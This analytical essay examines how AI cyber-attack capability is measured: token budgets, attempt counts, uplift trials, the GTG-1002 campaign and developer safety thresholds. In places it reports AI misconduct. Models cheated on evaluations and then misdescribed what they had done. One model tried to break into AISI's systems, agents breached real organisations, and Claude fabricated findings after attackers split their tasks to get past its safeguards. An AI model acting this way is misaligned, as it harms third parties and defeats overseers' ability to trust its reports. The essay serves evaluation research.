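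### How many tries lie behind a score

Developers often publish the share of tasks a model solved at least once in several attempts, which can be far higher than its completion rate. Epoch AI found benchmarks that allowed one, eight, 12 and 16 attempts. The table shows the same model's average score for each number of attempts, assuming that attempts are independent and the model is equally likely to solve every task.

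| Completion rate | One attempt | Best of 8 | Best of 12 | Best of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 46% | 56% |
| 30% | 30% | 94% | 99% | Over 99% |

GPT-5.3-Codex has a combined pass rate of 80% on OpenAI's cyber ranges. According to Epoch AI, the suite has 15 ranges, and a model passes a range if any of its 16 attempts succeeds. If so, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the ranges at least once, and its success rate per attempt could be lower than 80%. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 36.7% on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, but that figure is the share of single runs it completed from beginning to end. Mythos 5 could therefore be the more reliable attacker despite its lower score.

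A single run may also contain many wrong answers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* allowed up to 999 submissions per run, and stopped a model early only when a separate AI judge found three or more submissions in a row to be essentially the same. Allowing repeated submissions is fair when a real target would give the same feedback, as a login page does when it rejects a password. Otherwise, evaluators should also publish the completion rate on the first submission.

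### Why failure under a cap is a lower bound

Every run has a limit, and a model that hasn't reached the objective by then gets the same score whether it was stuck or close to finishing. If the limit doesn't affect how the model behaves, any run that succeeds within 10 million tokens would also have succeeded with 100 million available. A completion rate measured under a limit is therefore a lower bound on the rate with more tokens.

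*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on AISI's ranges. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the person running the model. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could complete the attack called The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have shown every model failing.

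A cap of 50 million tokens would also have lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy. It succeeded in all 12 runs, but its median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at most 6 would have succeeded under the cap.

Repeated short attempts can't always replace one long attempt. An attacker with 100 million tokens could make one attempt with all of them or ten attempts of 10 million each. Short attempts work well when success depends on luck and each attempt has enough tokens to finish. On The Last Ones, all ten would have run out of tokens before finishing.

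AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and Irregular had already found this pattern on shorter cyber tasks. They gave models 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per task, far more than was usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For example, if raising the budget from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds five points, raising it to 40 million would add about five more.

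At the 50 million token limit, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. The cost per run can understate the cost of a successful attack, because the attacker also pays for failed runs. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If Mythos Preview's seven failed runs on The Last Ones each used the full 100 million tokens, it used between about 260 million and 330 million tokens for each of its three successes, counting the failed runs.

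Cost per success is high when the token budget is too small for many runs to finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. A criminal with many possible victims would want the budget with the lowest cost per success. A group with one target might choose a much larger budget, because even a small rise in the chance of success could be worth a few hundred dollars.

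Even when a result is a lower bound, more tokens may not bring success. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, finds diminishing returns and an eventual plateau in every period of model releases it examines. AISI also saw a plateau, on a set of healthcare tasks. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Network attacks often allow such checks, but a model that lacks a necessary skill may only repeat itself.

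The most useful way to report a failure is to show the model's progress at several budgets. A failure is good evidence that the model can't complete the attack with that scaffold if it stopped advancing long before the limit, but weak evidence if it was still advancing at the limit, as Mythos Preview was at 100 million tokens. AISI is trying to use this distinction to define how large a budget must be for a result to be informative.

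### Comparisons with human hours

The time a skilled person would need is a natural measure of how hard an attack is, and it helps evaluators choose a token budget. Across cyber and software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an AI agent needs rises roughly in line with human time. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's work. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the cap on its short cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest task the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to 14.

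Nobody has published timings of people completing The Last Ones. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours, while *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* estimates 14. Even for its short tasks, AISI timed experts on only a little over a third and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It had few human timings for the six tasks of eight hours or more, and it doesn't use its ranges to estimate time horizons.

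Even rough estimates of human working time can correct other measures of progress. The best run in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. By the paper's estimate, those steps would take a human about six of the 14 hours needed for all 32, or 43%.

For Zero Energy, cost is easier to compare than time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, which would buy less than two hours from a security tester who charged $100 an hour. The NCSC's reviewers had found no complete route through the network, so a person would surely need longer than that. The model is therefore cheaper even if estimates of human time are far off. But GPT-6 Astra's median time was 42.6 hours, more than a full working week, so a skilled team might be faster.

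### Runs that distort the count

The GPT-6 Astra run cut short by an infrastructure fault could be counted as a failure or left out. Counting it as a failure gives 11 successes in 12 runs, with an interval of 65% to 99%. Leaving it out is reasonable because the model did not cause the fault, whereas a run is a failure if the model crashes a machine it needed. Evaluators should decide how to treat an interrupted run before they know how it was going.

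Dropping interrupted runs can also inflate a model's success rate. Outages are more likely to interrupt long runs, and the longest runs may be the ones where the model is struggling. Evaluators should therefore replace each interrupted run with a new one from the original starting position, and publish how many they replaced.

Even when every run is sound, a success count can mislead if it is unclear which checkpoint was tested. AISI published results for an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview in April, but the checkpoint that Epoch AI calls "April" is the stronger one in AISI's May results. Epoch AI thinks this confusion explains some of the claims that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Pooling the two checkpoints' results, 3 of 10 and 6 of 10, would give a completion rate of 45%, which is wrong for both, so each count should name the exact checkpoint.

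Reporting only the best of several checkpoints tends to overstate the success rate. If evaluators gave five equally good checkpoints ten runs each, and each had a true completion rate of 30%, the chance that at least one would succeed in six or more runs is about 22%. It is fairer to choose a checkpoint using other tests and then measure it with fresh runs.

Range material can also leak into a model's training data. AISI has published a detailed description of The Last Ones, so later models may have been trained on it. Results from the first use of an unpublished range, like those on Zero Energy, are much less likely to be affected. If evaluators suspect a leak, they should label the result as performance on a familiar range and take the completion rate from an altered version of the range.

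A model can also reach the objective by exploiting the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not allow. Every model AISI checked tried this in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of attempted cheating on cyber evaluations from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. An attempt matters most here if it produced the success. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, none includes a successful cheat. Asking the models would not be enough, because they often did not report what they had done or described it as allowed.

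When a run exploits a fault in the simulation, the practical question is whether the same fault could exist at a real company. A misconfigured router like Zero Energy's could, so runs that used it count as successes from the starting position it created. A scoring program that reveals the answer has no equivalent at the engineering firm, so a run that succeeds that way should not count as completed, and evaluators should fix the fault and run the test again. If a model tries to cheat, fails, and then reaches the objective legitimately, the run still counts as a success.

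Failures on a task that evaluators later find to be impossible don't measure the model's skill and should not be counted. AISI once accidentally set up an impossible cyber task. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

The same case shows a risk of giving models internet access. AISI left access on for 122 range runs with seven models because a capable human attacker would have it. But it also lets a model search for a published solution or reach systems it isn't authorised to attack. Evaluators should stop a run that leaves the permitted network and report it separately, whether or not the model was close to its objective.

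## From success on a range to uplift for attackers

Uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats as a change in human capability or performance that AI access causes, is the difference between two results for the same attacker:

uplift = Y(attacker with AI) − Y(attacker without AI)

Y can be any result the attacker cares about, such as the chance of stealing the engineering firm's designs or the number of firms robbed in a month.

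An autonomous run measures neither the attackers' success rate with AI nor their success rate without it. Suppose a system completes 60% of its attacks alone, and a criminal group can hand the whole job over to it. If the group would have succeeded 5% of the time without AI, the uplift is 55 percentage points. If it would have succeeded 60% of the time, there is no uplift, and if it would have succeeded 80% of the time, handing over the job lowers its success rate by 20 points. The range result is the same in all three cases. AISI did not measure help to a human attacker on Zero Energy either.

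The without-AI term also depends on what the attacker is assumed to have already. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe human uplift studies as measuring AI's effect relative to a status quo. An attacker's status quo includes search engines, free hacking tools and people for hire, and by late 2026 it also includes older AI models that anyone can download. A new model might therefore add very little to what the attacker can do with an older one, even if it adds a lot compared with no AI.

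### From the range to the attacker

Anyone who concludes from a range result that AI makes attackers more capable relies on four claims: the system completes the attack alone, an attacker can obtain and direct it, that attacker could not have done as well with existing tools or hired help, and real targets resemble the range.

AI can help attackers even if people have to set it up, because uplift doesn't require full autonomy. The consultancy Booz Allen found that only one of 18 models could carry out a whole attack, though it argues that models able to do part of an intrusion can greatly reduce the time and expertise an attacker needs. This is plausible, but Booz Allen inferred it from the models' own runs. Only a test with people can show whether a novice could take over where a model gets stuck, because that depends on the novice.

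It is harder to tell whether attackers can get the system, because the public versions have safeguards. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the participants with AI in its trial got at least one refusal, and that 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. A developer can also close an attacker's account halfway through an attack. But the refusals made participants less efficient without making the models useless, and an attacker can avoid hosted models. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open-source models for intelligence work. Safeguards are therefore a stronger reason to doubt uplift from the newest closed models than from models a year old.

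Range results give the least support to the claim about existing tools and hired help. Attackers could download attack software, buy access to a network or pay a skilled intruder long before they had AI. If a group can already afford a competent intruder, a model that does the same job may only save it money. However, a hired intruder may cheat the group, inform on it or refuse the work, and many would-be attackers don't know where to find one. An attacker with no criminal contacts but enough money for a run like those on Zero Energy could gain a great deal if the model were available to them, but range results can't show how many such attackers there are.

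The usual objection to the last claim is that ranges lack security teams and often leave out initial access, and the usual reply is that attackers can choose poorly protected victims. The availability of such victims is good evidence that attacks with AI would succeed, but weaker evidence of uplift, because attackers without AI can already rob them. Uplift is largest on targets of intermediate difficulty, since attackers succeed with or without AI on very easy targets and fail either way on very hard ones. A range that is much easier or harder than real networks can therefore give a misleading estimate of uplift even if every run on it is sound.

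### A novice and an expert team

Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish gains in capability from gains in throughput. The difference matters when comparing two hypothetical attackers, a novice who can't get past the first laptop without AI and an expert team that already completes 60% of its attacks. An AI system that completes 60% of attacks gives the novice a new capability, while it lets the expert team run 20 attacks a month instead of one.

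| | Novice | Expert team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completion rate without AI | 0% | 60% |
| Completion rate with AI | 60% | 60% |
| Attacks per month without AI | 1 | 1 |
| Attacks per month with AI | 1 | 20 |
| Extra thefts per month | 0.6 | 11.4 |

The novice's completion rate rises by 60 percentage points and the team's stays the same, but the team's increase in thefts is 19 times the novice's. An evaluator who reports only completion rates would miss all of the team's uplift.

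The firm loses its designs whether the novice has become more skilled or the AI system carried out the whole intrusion. But the novice still has to pick a victim, recognise which files are valuable, find a buyer and avoid arrest. If they can't do these things, a 60% completion rate on the range will translate into a much lower rate of profitable theft. The total danger also depends on how many novices want to try, so a small gain for each of 10,000 people could matter more than one team's 11 extra thefts.

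The figure of 20 for the expert team is doubtful, because the cost and length of autonomous runs suggest how many attacks the team could afford but not how many its members could supervise. Members would still have to choose victims, check what the system reports and deal with the stolen data. If that takes a full day per attack, each person might manage about 20 attacks a month, however cheap tokens become. A team that could have hired more people would also have expanded without AI, though at a higher cost.

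### How a range could measure uplift

Evaluators can measure uplift directly by putting people on the range. They would recruit volunteers, group them by skill, and randomly assign half of each group to work with AI and half without. Everyone would get the same objective, time limit and ordinary tools, and an identical network in the same starting condition. Within each skill group, the difference in completion rate between the two halves would estimate the average uplift for people of that skill, on that range, with that AI system.

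Randomisation matters because people who choose to use AI may be keener, more experienced or better at finding new tools than those who don't. Any of these traits could explain a difference in results.

Running the AI system alone on the same tasks would also help, because people can make it perform worse. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) did part of this. The study gave 41 people at a hacking competition an AI assistant, recorded how they used it, and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges in parallel. This design can show whether people add anything to what the AI does alone, but it can't measure uplift because all 41 had the assistant.

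A trial needs many more people than a benchmark needs runs. If 30% of novices could finish an attack without AI and 48% could with it, evaluators would need about 110 novices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect gains in throughput, they would also have to give teams several networks and enough time to attack them all, then count completed attacks per working hour. However large the trial, law-abiding volunteers on a lawful range may behave differently from criminals.

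### The trials so far

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's test of its Llama 3 405B model with 62 volunteers from its staff. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each volunteer first spent an hour on a hacking challenge with access to search engines but no language model. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, in which they were encouraged to use Llama. The challenges had four phases, from reconnaissance to privilege escalation.

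| Volunteers | Phases completed with Llama | Average time per phase with Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s shorter |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s shorter |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice completed all the phases with or without Llama.

The trial was not randomised, since everyone worked without Llama first. The volunteers could then use what they had learned in the first hour, which would make Llama look better. Meta could have balanced out this practice effect by having half the volunteers start with Llama. Some volunteers may also have been short of time because the session ran into their meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's answers, which would make Llama look worse. Success rates varied so much that the trial could detect only large effects.

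Wan and colleagues also ran Llama 3 models on their own against a single Windows machine, and in 85 runs every attempt to exploit it failed. Both the trial with people and the autonomous test therefore indicated that Llama 3 added little. This is weak evidence that the two methods would give similar results for a strong model, because a model that can do almost nothing will do poorly on either.

RAND ran a larger trial, this time randomised, between September 2025 and January 2026. AISI commissioned it to study how AI affects less skilled attackers. Half of the 157 participants had AI tools, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest had none. They worked on three end-to-end attack chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. The estimates for completing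 whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

These results don't show that the uplift was zero. Each half of the trial had only about 78 people, of all skill levels, so it could easily have missed a true gain of 18 points among novices. On the harder chains, participants were so far from finishing that a small improvement in skill would not have changed the completion rate.

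Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI helped them more by giving them some basic skills and the motivation to continue than by assisting with every later step. Novices who finished a challenge were also 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences were not significant either. The speed figures cover only people who finished, so if AI changed who finished, randomisation no longer guarantees that the groups with and without AI are comparable.

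In April 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved them all for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. Staff intervened only a little, to get around processes that had hung. The agent took less than an hour on each challenge, while people in the trial had up to eight hours.

RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is much better evidence of uplift than an ordinary range result, because the trial had already measured how people do on the same tasks without AI. They achieved almost nothing on the harder ones, so the gain from using the agent could be very large. However, RAND did not watch novices use the agent, and some may find it daunting to install. The models were also newer than those in the trial and could run commands themselves,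 so the comparison can't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of no longer needing a person to carry out their advice.

The trial also quickly became a poor guide to current AI. Its last sessions took place in January, and by the time RAND published the results in May, publicly available agents had solved every challenge in it. Anyone who cites it as evidence that AI barely helps attackers should say that it tested chatbots from 2025.

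In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more from AI than technical participants, but a much larger competition suggests the opposite. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges over three days. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse with it. Hack The Box did not randomly assign teams to use AI, so the AI teams may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its own report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, addresses the heads of security who buy such training. RAND's trial was better designed, but the difference it found between skill groups is too uncertain to show who gains more.

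### The GTG-1002 campaign

Reports of real attacks don't rely on artificial networks or law-abiding volunteers, but they have no comparison group. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

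The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own and passed them to copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

People chose the targets and made decisions at three main points in an attack. They approved the change from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to move through the network, and decided which data to take and keep. In one of Anthropic's examples, the human operator spent only two to ten minutes while Claude worked for one to four hours. In another, where Claude searched a stolen database, the operator spent five to 20 minutes and Claude worked for two to six hours.

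People therefore contributed about 1% to 14% of the working time in these examples, while Anthropic puts the human share of total effort at 10–20%. The overall figure may include choosing targets and setting up the software, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it measured effort. Neither figure measures how much people contributed to the result, because five minutes spent choosing the right victim may matter more than several hours of scanning.

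Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. On a range, a scoring program can reject a false result immediately, without any work by the attacker, so a completion rate may leave out the human checking that a real attack would require.

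The account as a whole also warrants caution. Anthropic saw only the group's use of Claude, so it may have missed work that people did elsewhere. It inferred autonomy partly from the speed and number of requests, which are good evidence that nobody typed each command but poor evidence of how much planning people did beforehand. The report names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that outside investigators could use to check it. Anthropic also sells Claude and uses the report to recommend AI for cyber defence.

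If the account is broadly right, attackers can connect a model to common tools and use it through most phases of an attack on real networks, so ranges test a way of working that attackers have adopted. Readers can't use the campaign to check the completion rates on ranges, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 30 targets the group attacked in earnest or how far each failed attempt got.

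The attackers in this case also resemble the expert team much more than the novice. Anthropic describes a well-resourced, professionally coordinated group, which could presumably have broken into some of these organisations without AI. In a later analysis, Anthropic noted that the campaign used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers do, and that it stood out because an AI agent coordinated them. This suggests a gain in speed and scale, but the size of the gain is unknown because nobody has published how many organisations the group attacked in a typical month before it had Claude. A campaign by an experienced group is also little evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that less experienced groups might now be able to do the same, though the suggestion may be right.

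### What the NCSC has seen

The NCSC's annual review covers far more attacks, but in less detail. In the year to August 2026, the agency received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro. These totals cover all attacks, whether or not they used AI. The NCSC says AI makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute, and at greater scale".

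When the NCSC looked at how real attackers were using AI, it found no new kinds of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, a summary for the technology industry. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that most successful attacks still relied on known vulnerabilities, weak credentials and deceiving people, although attackers increasingly used AI to find and exploit weaknesses faster. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, made the same point at the launch in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*.

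These findings are consistent with a gain in throughput, and they make ranges built around familiar weaknesses, such as The Last Ones, more relevant than a critic might expect. They are also consistent with a gain in capability, because a novice who uses AI to carry out a ten-year-old kind of attack has gained a great deal, even though the NCSC already knows that kind of attack.

The review can't show how large either gain is. Victims often can't tell whether an intruder used AI, so the NCSC may miss many AI-assisted attacks. Even an accurate count would include some that the same people would have carried out without AI. And the review period ended in August 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the absence of new kinds of attack is no evidence about what attackers could do with the models that solved Zero Energy.

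Some AI agents have also broken into real organisations by accident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, according to the testing organisation METR, and Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. These incidents confirm that agents can break into organisations outside a test network that never agreed to take part. They don't measure uplift, because the agents belonged to AI developers. An outside attacker would have needed to obtain and direct the agents, and might have been able to break into the same organisations without them.

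## End-to-end attacks in developers' safety thresholds

Some AI developers refer to end-to-end attacks in their safety policies. These policies set capability levels and commit the developer to certain safeguards once a model reaches them. The definition of end-to-end success can therefore affect whether a company releases a model, or even continues to train it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up their operations. It could do this by automating end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before releasing the model.

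Critical also has two alternative conditions. The first is that the model can develop zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", at all levels of severity and without human intervention. Zero-day exploits are working attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The second is that the model, told only the broad goal, can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking "hardened targets". A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

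This wording dates from April 2025, when OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it applied the 2025 conditions to GPT-6 Astra.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High level is vague and depends on automation, although AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything. The objection is only partly right, because the framework introduces automation with the word "including". OpenAI could therefore also rate a model High for helping people remove a bottleneck. But the framework doesn't say how much help would be enough, and autonomous runs on a cyber range wouldn't measure that help.

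### Google and Anthropic

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one critical capability level for cyber, which a model reaches if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition doesn't mention autonomy, hardened targets or complete attacks, so a model could reach this level without ever finishing a range, by helping many people with parts of their attacks. Finishing every range might not be enough to reach it if the people who could use the model would do as much harm without it.

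Google compares the harm with a baseline without generative AI. A new model could therefore reach the level even if it adds little to what attackers can already do with older models. Google considers other public models later, when it decides whether the remaining risk from a release is acceptable.

Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches the critical level. If Google concludes that the model is still far from that level, it may move the alert threshold. A news report that a Google model "hit a cyber threshold" could therefore refer to either an early warning or the critical level.

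Anthropic's policy is harder to compare. In a log of policy changes up to May 2026, Anthropic (2026) discusses thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, but names no cyber threshold for a model such as Mythos Preview to cross. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is organised around a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, which assess the risks from all the company's deployed models and can include cyber risk.

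### Testing OpenAI's wording on a range

Four phrases in OpenAI's definition of Critical largely determine what qualifies. The table shows what a range would need in order to test each.

| Phrase | What the range or test would need |
| --- | --- |
| "hardened targets" | Several well-configured networks by different designers, with current updates and working outer defences |
| "novel strategies" | No planted path or published solution, and experts who compare each run with known attacks |
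| "given only a high level desired goal" | An instruction such as "obtain this firm's designs", with no information about where they are |
| "without human intervention" | A full record of everything people did during the run |

The framework doesn't define "hardened". High refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, so Critical presumably requires more, but how much more is unclear. The standard in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes monitoring that could disrupt the model. By that standard, the range would also need an active defender, and Zero Energy would not qualify.

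"Novel" is hard to apply because almost every intrusion combines familiar steps in a slightly new way. If that were enough, the word would exclude almost nothing. The framework's own examples are previously unknown flaws and new methods of command and control, which are more demanding. A range with a planted attack path can't test for novelty unless the model finds a different path.

A goal can also be too specific. "Take control of the research domain" reveals which part of the network matters, but the criminal group attacking the engineering firm would have to work that out. Evaluators like narrow goals because a program can check whether the model has met them. To test the broader wording, they could place the designs among thousands of worthless files and judge what the model retrieves.

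"Without human intervention" strictly applies only to the zero-day condition. OpenAI's plain-language summary of Critical is looser and refers to a model working without a person guiding each step. Someone who corrects a model three times in 40 hours has intervened without guiding each step.

### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

In June 2026, OpenAI found in tests that GPT-5.6 Sol could identify flaws and build parts of an exploit but could not carry out a complete attack alone, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold. The finding was preliminary, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, but OpenAI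 paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI quotes both conditions for Critical but doesn't say which one Astra met. It probably relied on the zero-day condition. OpenAI summarizes Astra as able to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, which closely matches that condition. So does most of the evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which lists no cyber range run by OpenAI itself.

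| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SRE-Bench, best of four attempts | Work out how programs function without their source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws, nearly all unknown, in software like OpenAI's own | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular), average | Complete multi-stage attacks | 59% | 27% |

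Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working exploits. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated, because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

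The strongest evidence came from two tests on widely used products, a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra had the products' source code, web access and up to 64 sub-agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours.

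The experts noticed the problem and set a new task, but they did none of the technical work. The second result is best described as an unaided success by a model that already had an attack on a weaker version.

On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine within 12 hours. OpenAI calls this an "end-to-end exploit", but the attack takes place on a single computer and involves no initial access or lateral movement. It is therefore end-to-end in a much narrower sense than an attack that completes a range.

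Whether these results meet the zero-day condition depends mostly on the word "many". OpenAI describes success against one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, and other tests add databases and phones. The framework lets OpenAI weigh all the available evidence, so the decision didn't require any particular score. OpenAI's judgement seems reasonable to me, but someone who read "many" strictly could accept all the results and still disagree.

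### Irregular's assessment

Irregular provided the system card's only outside cyber evidence and its only evidence on multi-stage attacks. Astra completed 9 of the 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had completed before. This is some support for the whole-attack condition, though Astra's average success rate was only 59%.

FrontierCyber uses current products with no planted flaws, so it is more directly relevant to the zero-day condition. Astra solved 63% of the challenges Irregular labelled Easy, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the seven Elite ones. The labels reflect predicted difficulty, and since Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, they are at best a rough guide to actual difficulty. Seven challenges are too few to show that the model can't solve Elite targets.

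Irregular's finding that Astra did not succeed against any "fully hardened targets" still seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of its own browser test, but differences between the tests may explain this. In Irregular's browser case, the test configuration had switched off the sandbox, which confines an attack to part of the browser, so the exploit alone would not have compromised an ordinary installation. In OpenAI's test, Astra got past the sandbox. OpenAI also gave the model web access, while Irregular tested it without the public internet.

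Astra may not do as well on a monitored network. In Irregular's tests, its average success rate on evasion tasks was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol and 49% for the much older GPT-5.2-Codex. If the tasks were comparable, models hardly improved at avoiding detection over that period, even though they became far better at completing long attacks.

### Whether Zero Energy supports the designation

Constantin reports that AISI said its December results support OpenAI's view that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both meet the Critical threshold. Because Zero Energy is a simulated company, success there doesn't show that a model can break many real-world critical systems. It is mainly evidence that the model meets the whole-attack condition. Either condition is enough to meet the threshold, so AISI's results support the designation, though on different grounds from those OpenAI appears to have used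 in September.

The support is strongest for "novel strategies", because the range had no planted attack path and the models did what AISI considered original research. The models also worked from an objective alone, although a fairly narrow one. The support is weakest for "hardened targets", because the router error and other gaps left the network less protected than AISI intended, and nobody was defending it.

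OpenAI had not rated GPT-5.6 Sol as Critical, and Sol failed every run, so the range separated the models the same way OpenAI's designation did. If Sol had also succeeded, Zero Energy would have shown much less about where Critical begins. The pattern gives some support to OpenAI's judgement, but it rests on three models from one company.

I think AISI is right that the result supports the designation, though the result alone would not have shown that the whole-attack condition was met. The Astra models would need to succeed on several properly finished ranges with active defenders to show that. But if the zero-day condition was already met in September, the designation doesn't depend on the results of those tests.

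### A declaration is not a demonstration

Developers set thresholds so that they will act in time, and adding safeguards unnecessarily can cost far less than failing to add them when they are needed. Suppose extra safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent $500 million of harm if a model has a dangerous capability. They are worth adding once the probability that the model has it exceeds 2% (10 divided by 500). At 5%, the developer should act even though the model probably lacks the capability. OpenAI's framework is concerned with far larger harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which can justify acting on even weaker evidence.

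OpenAI has taken precautions on this basis before. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Anthropic took a similar precaution with its threshold for AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

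Developers may also count results cautiously. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge in the GPT-6 Astra system card, the model refused many questions and got 63% right, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. That is sensible for a safety decision, since a refusal may hide knowledge that a determined user could extract, but the adjusted score is weak evidence that the model could answer the questions. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology partly because of such adjusted scores, and says that laboratory studies may change that conclusion.

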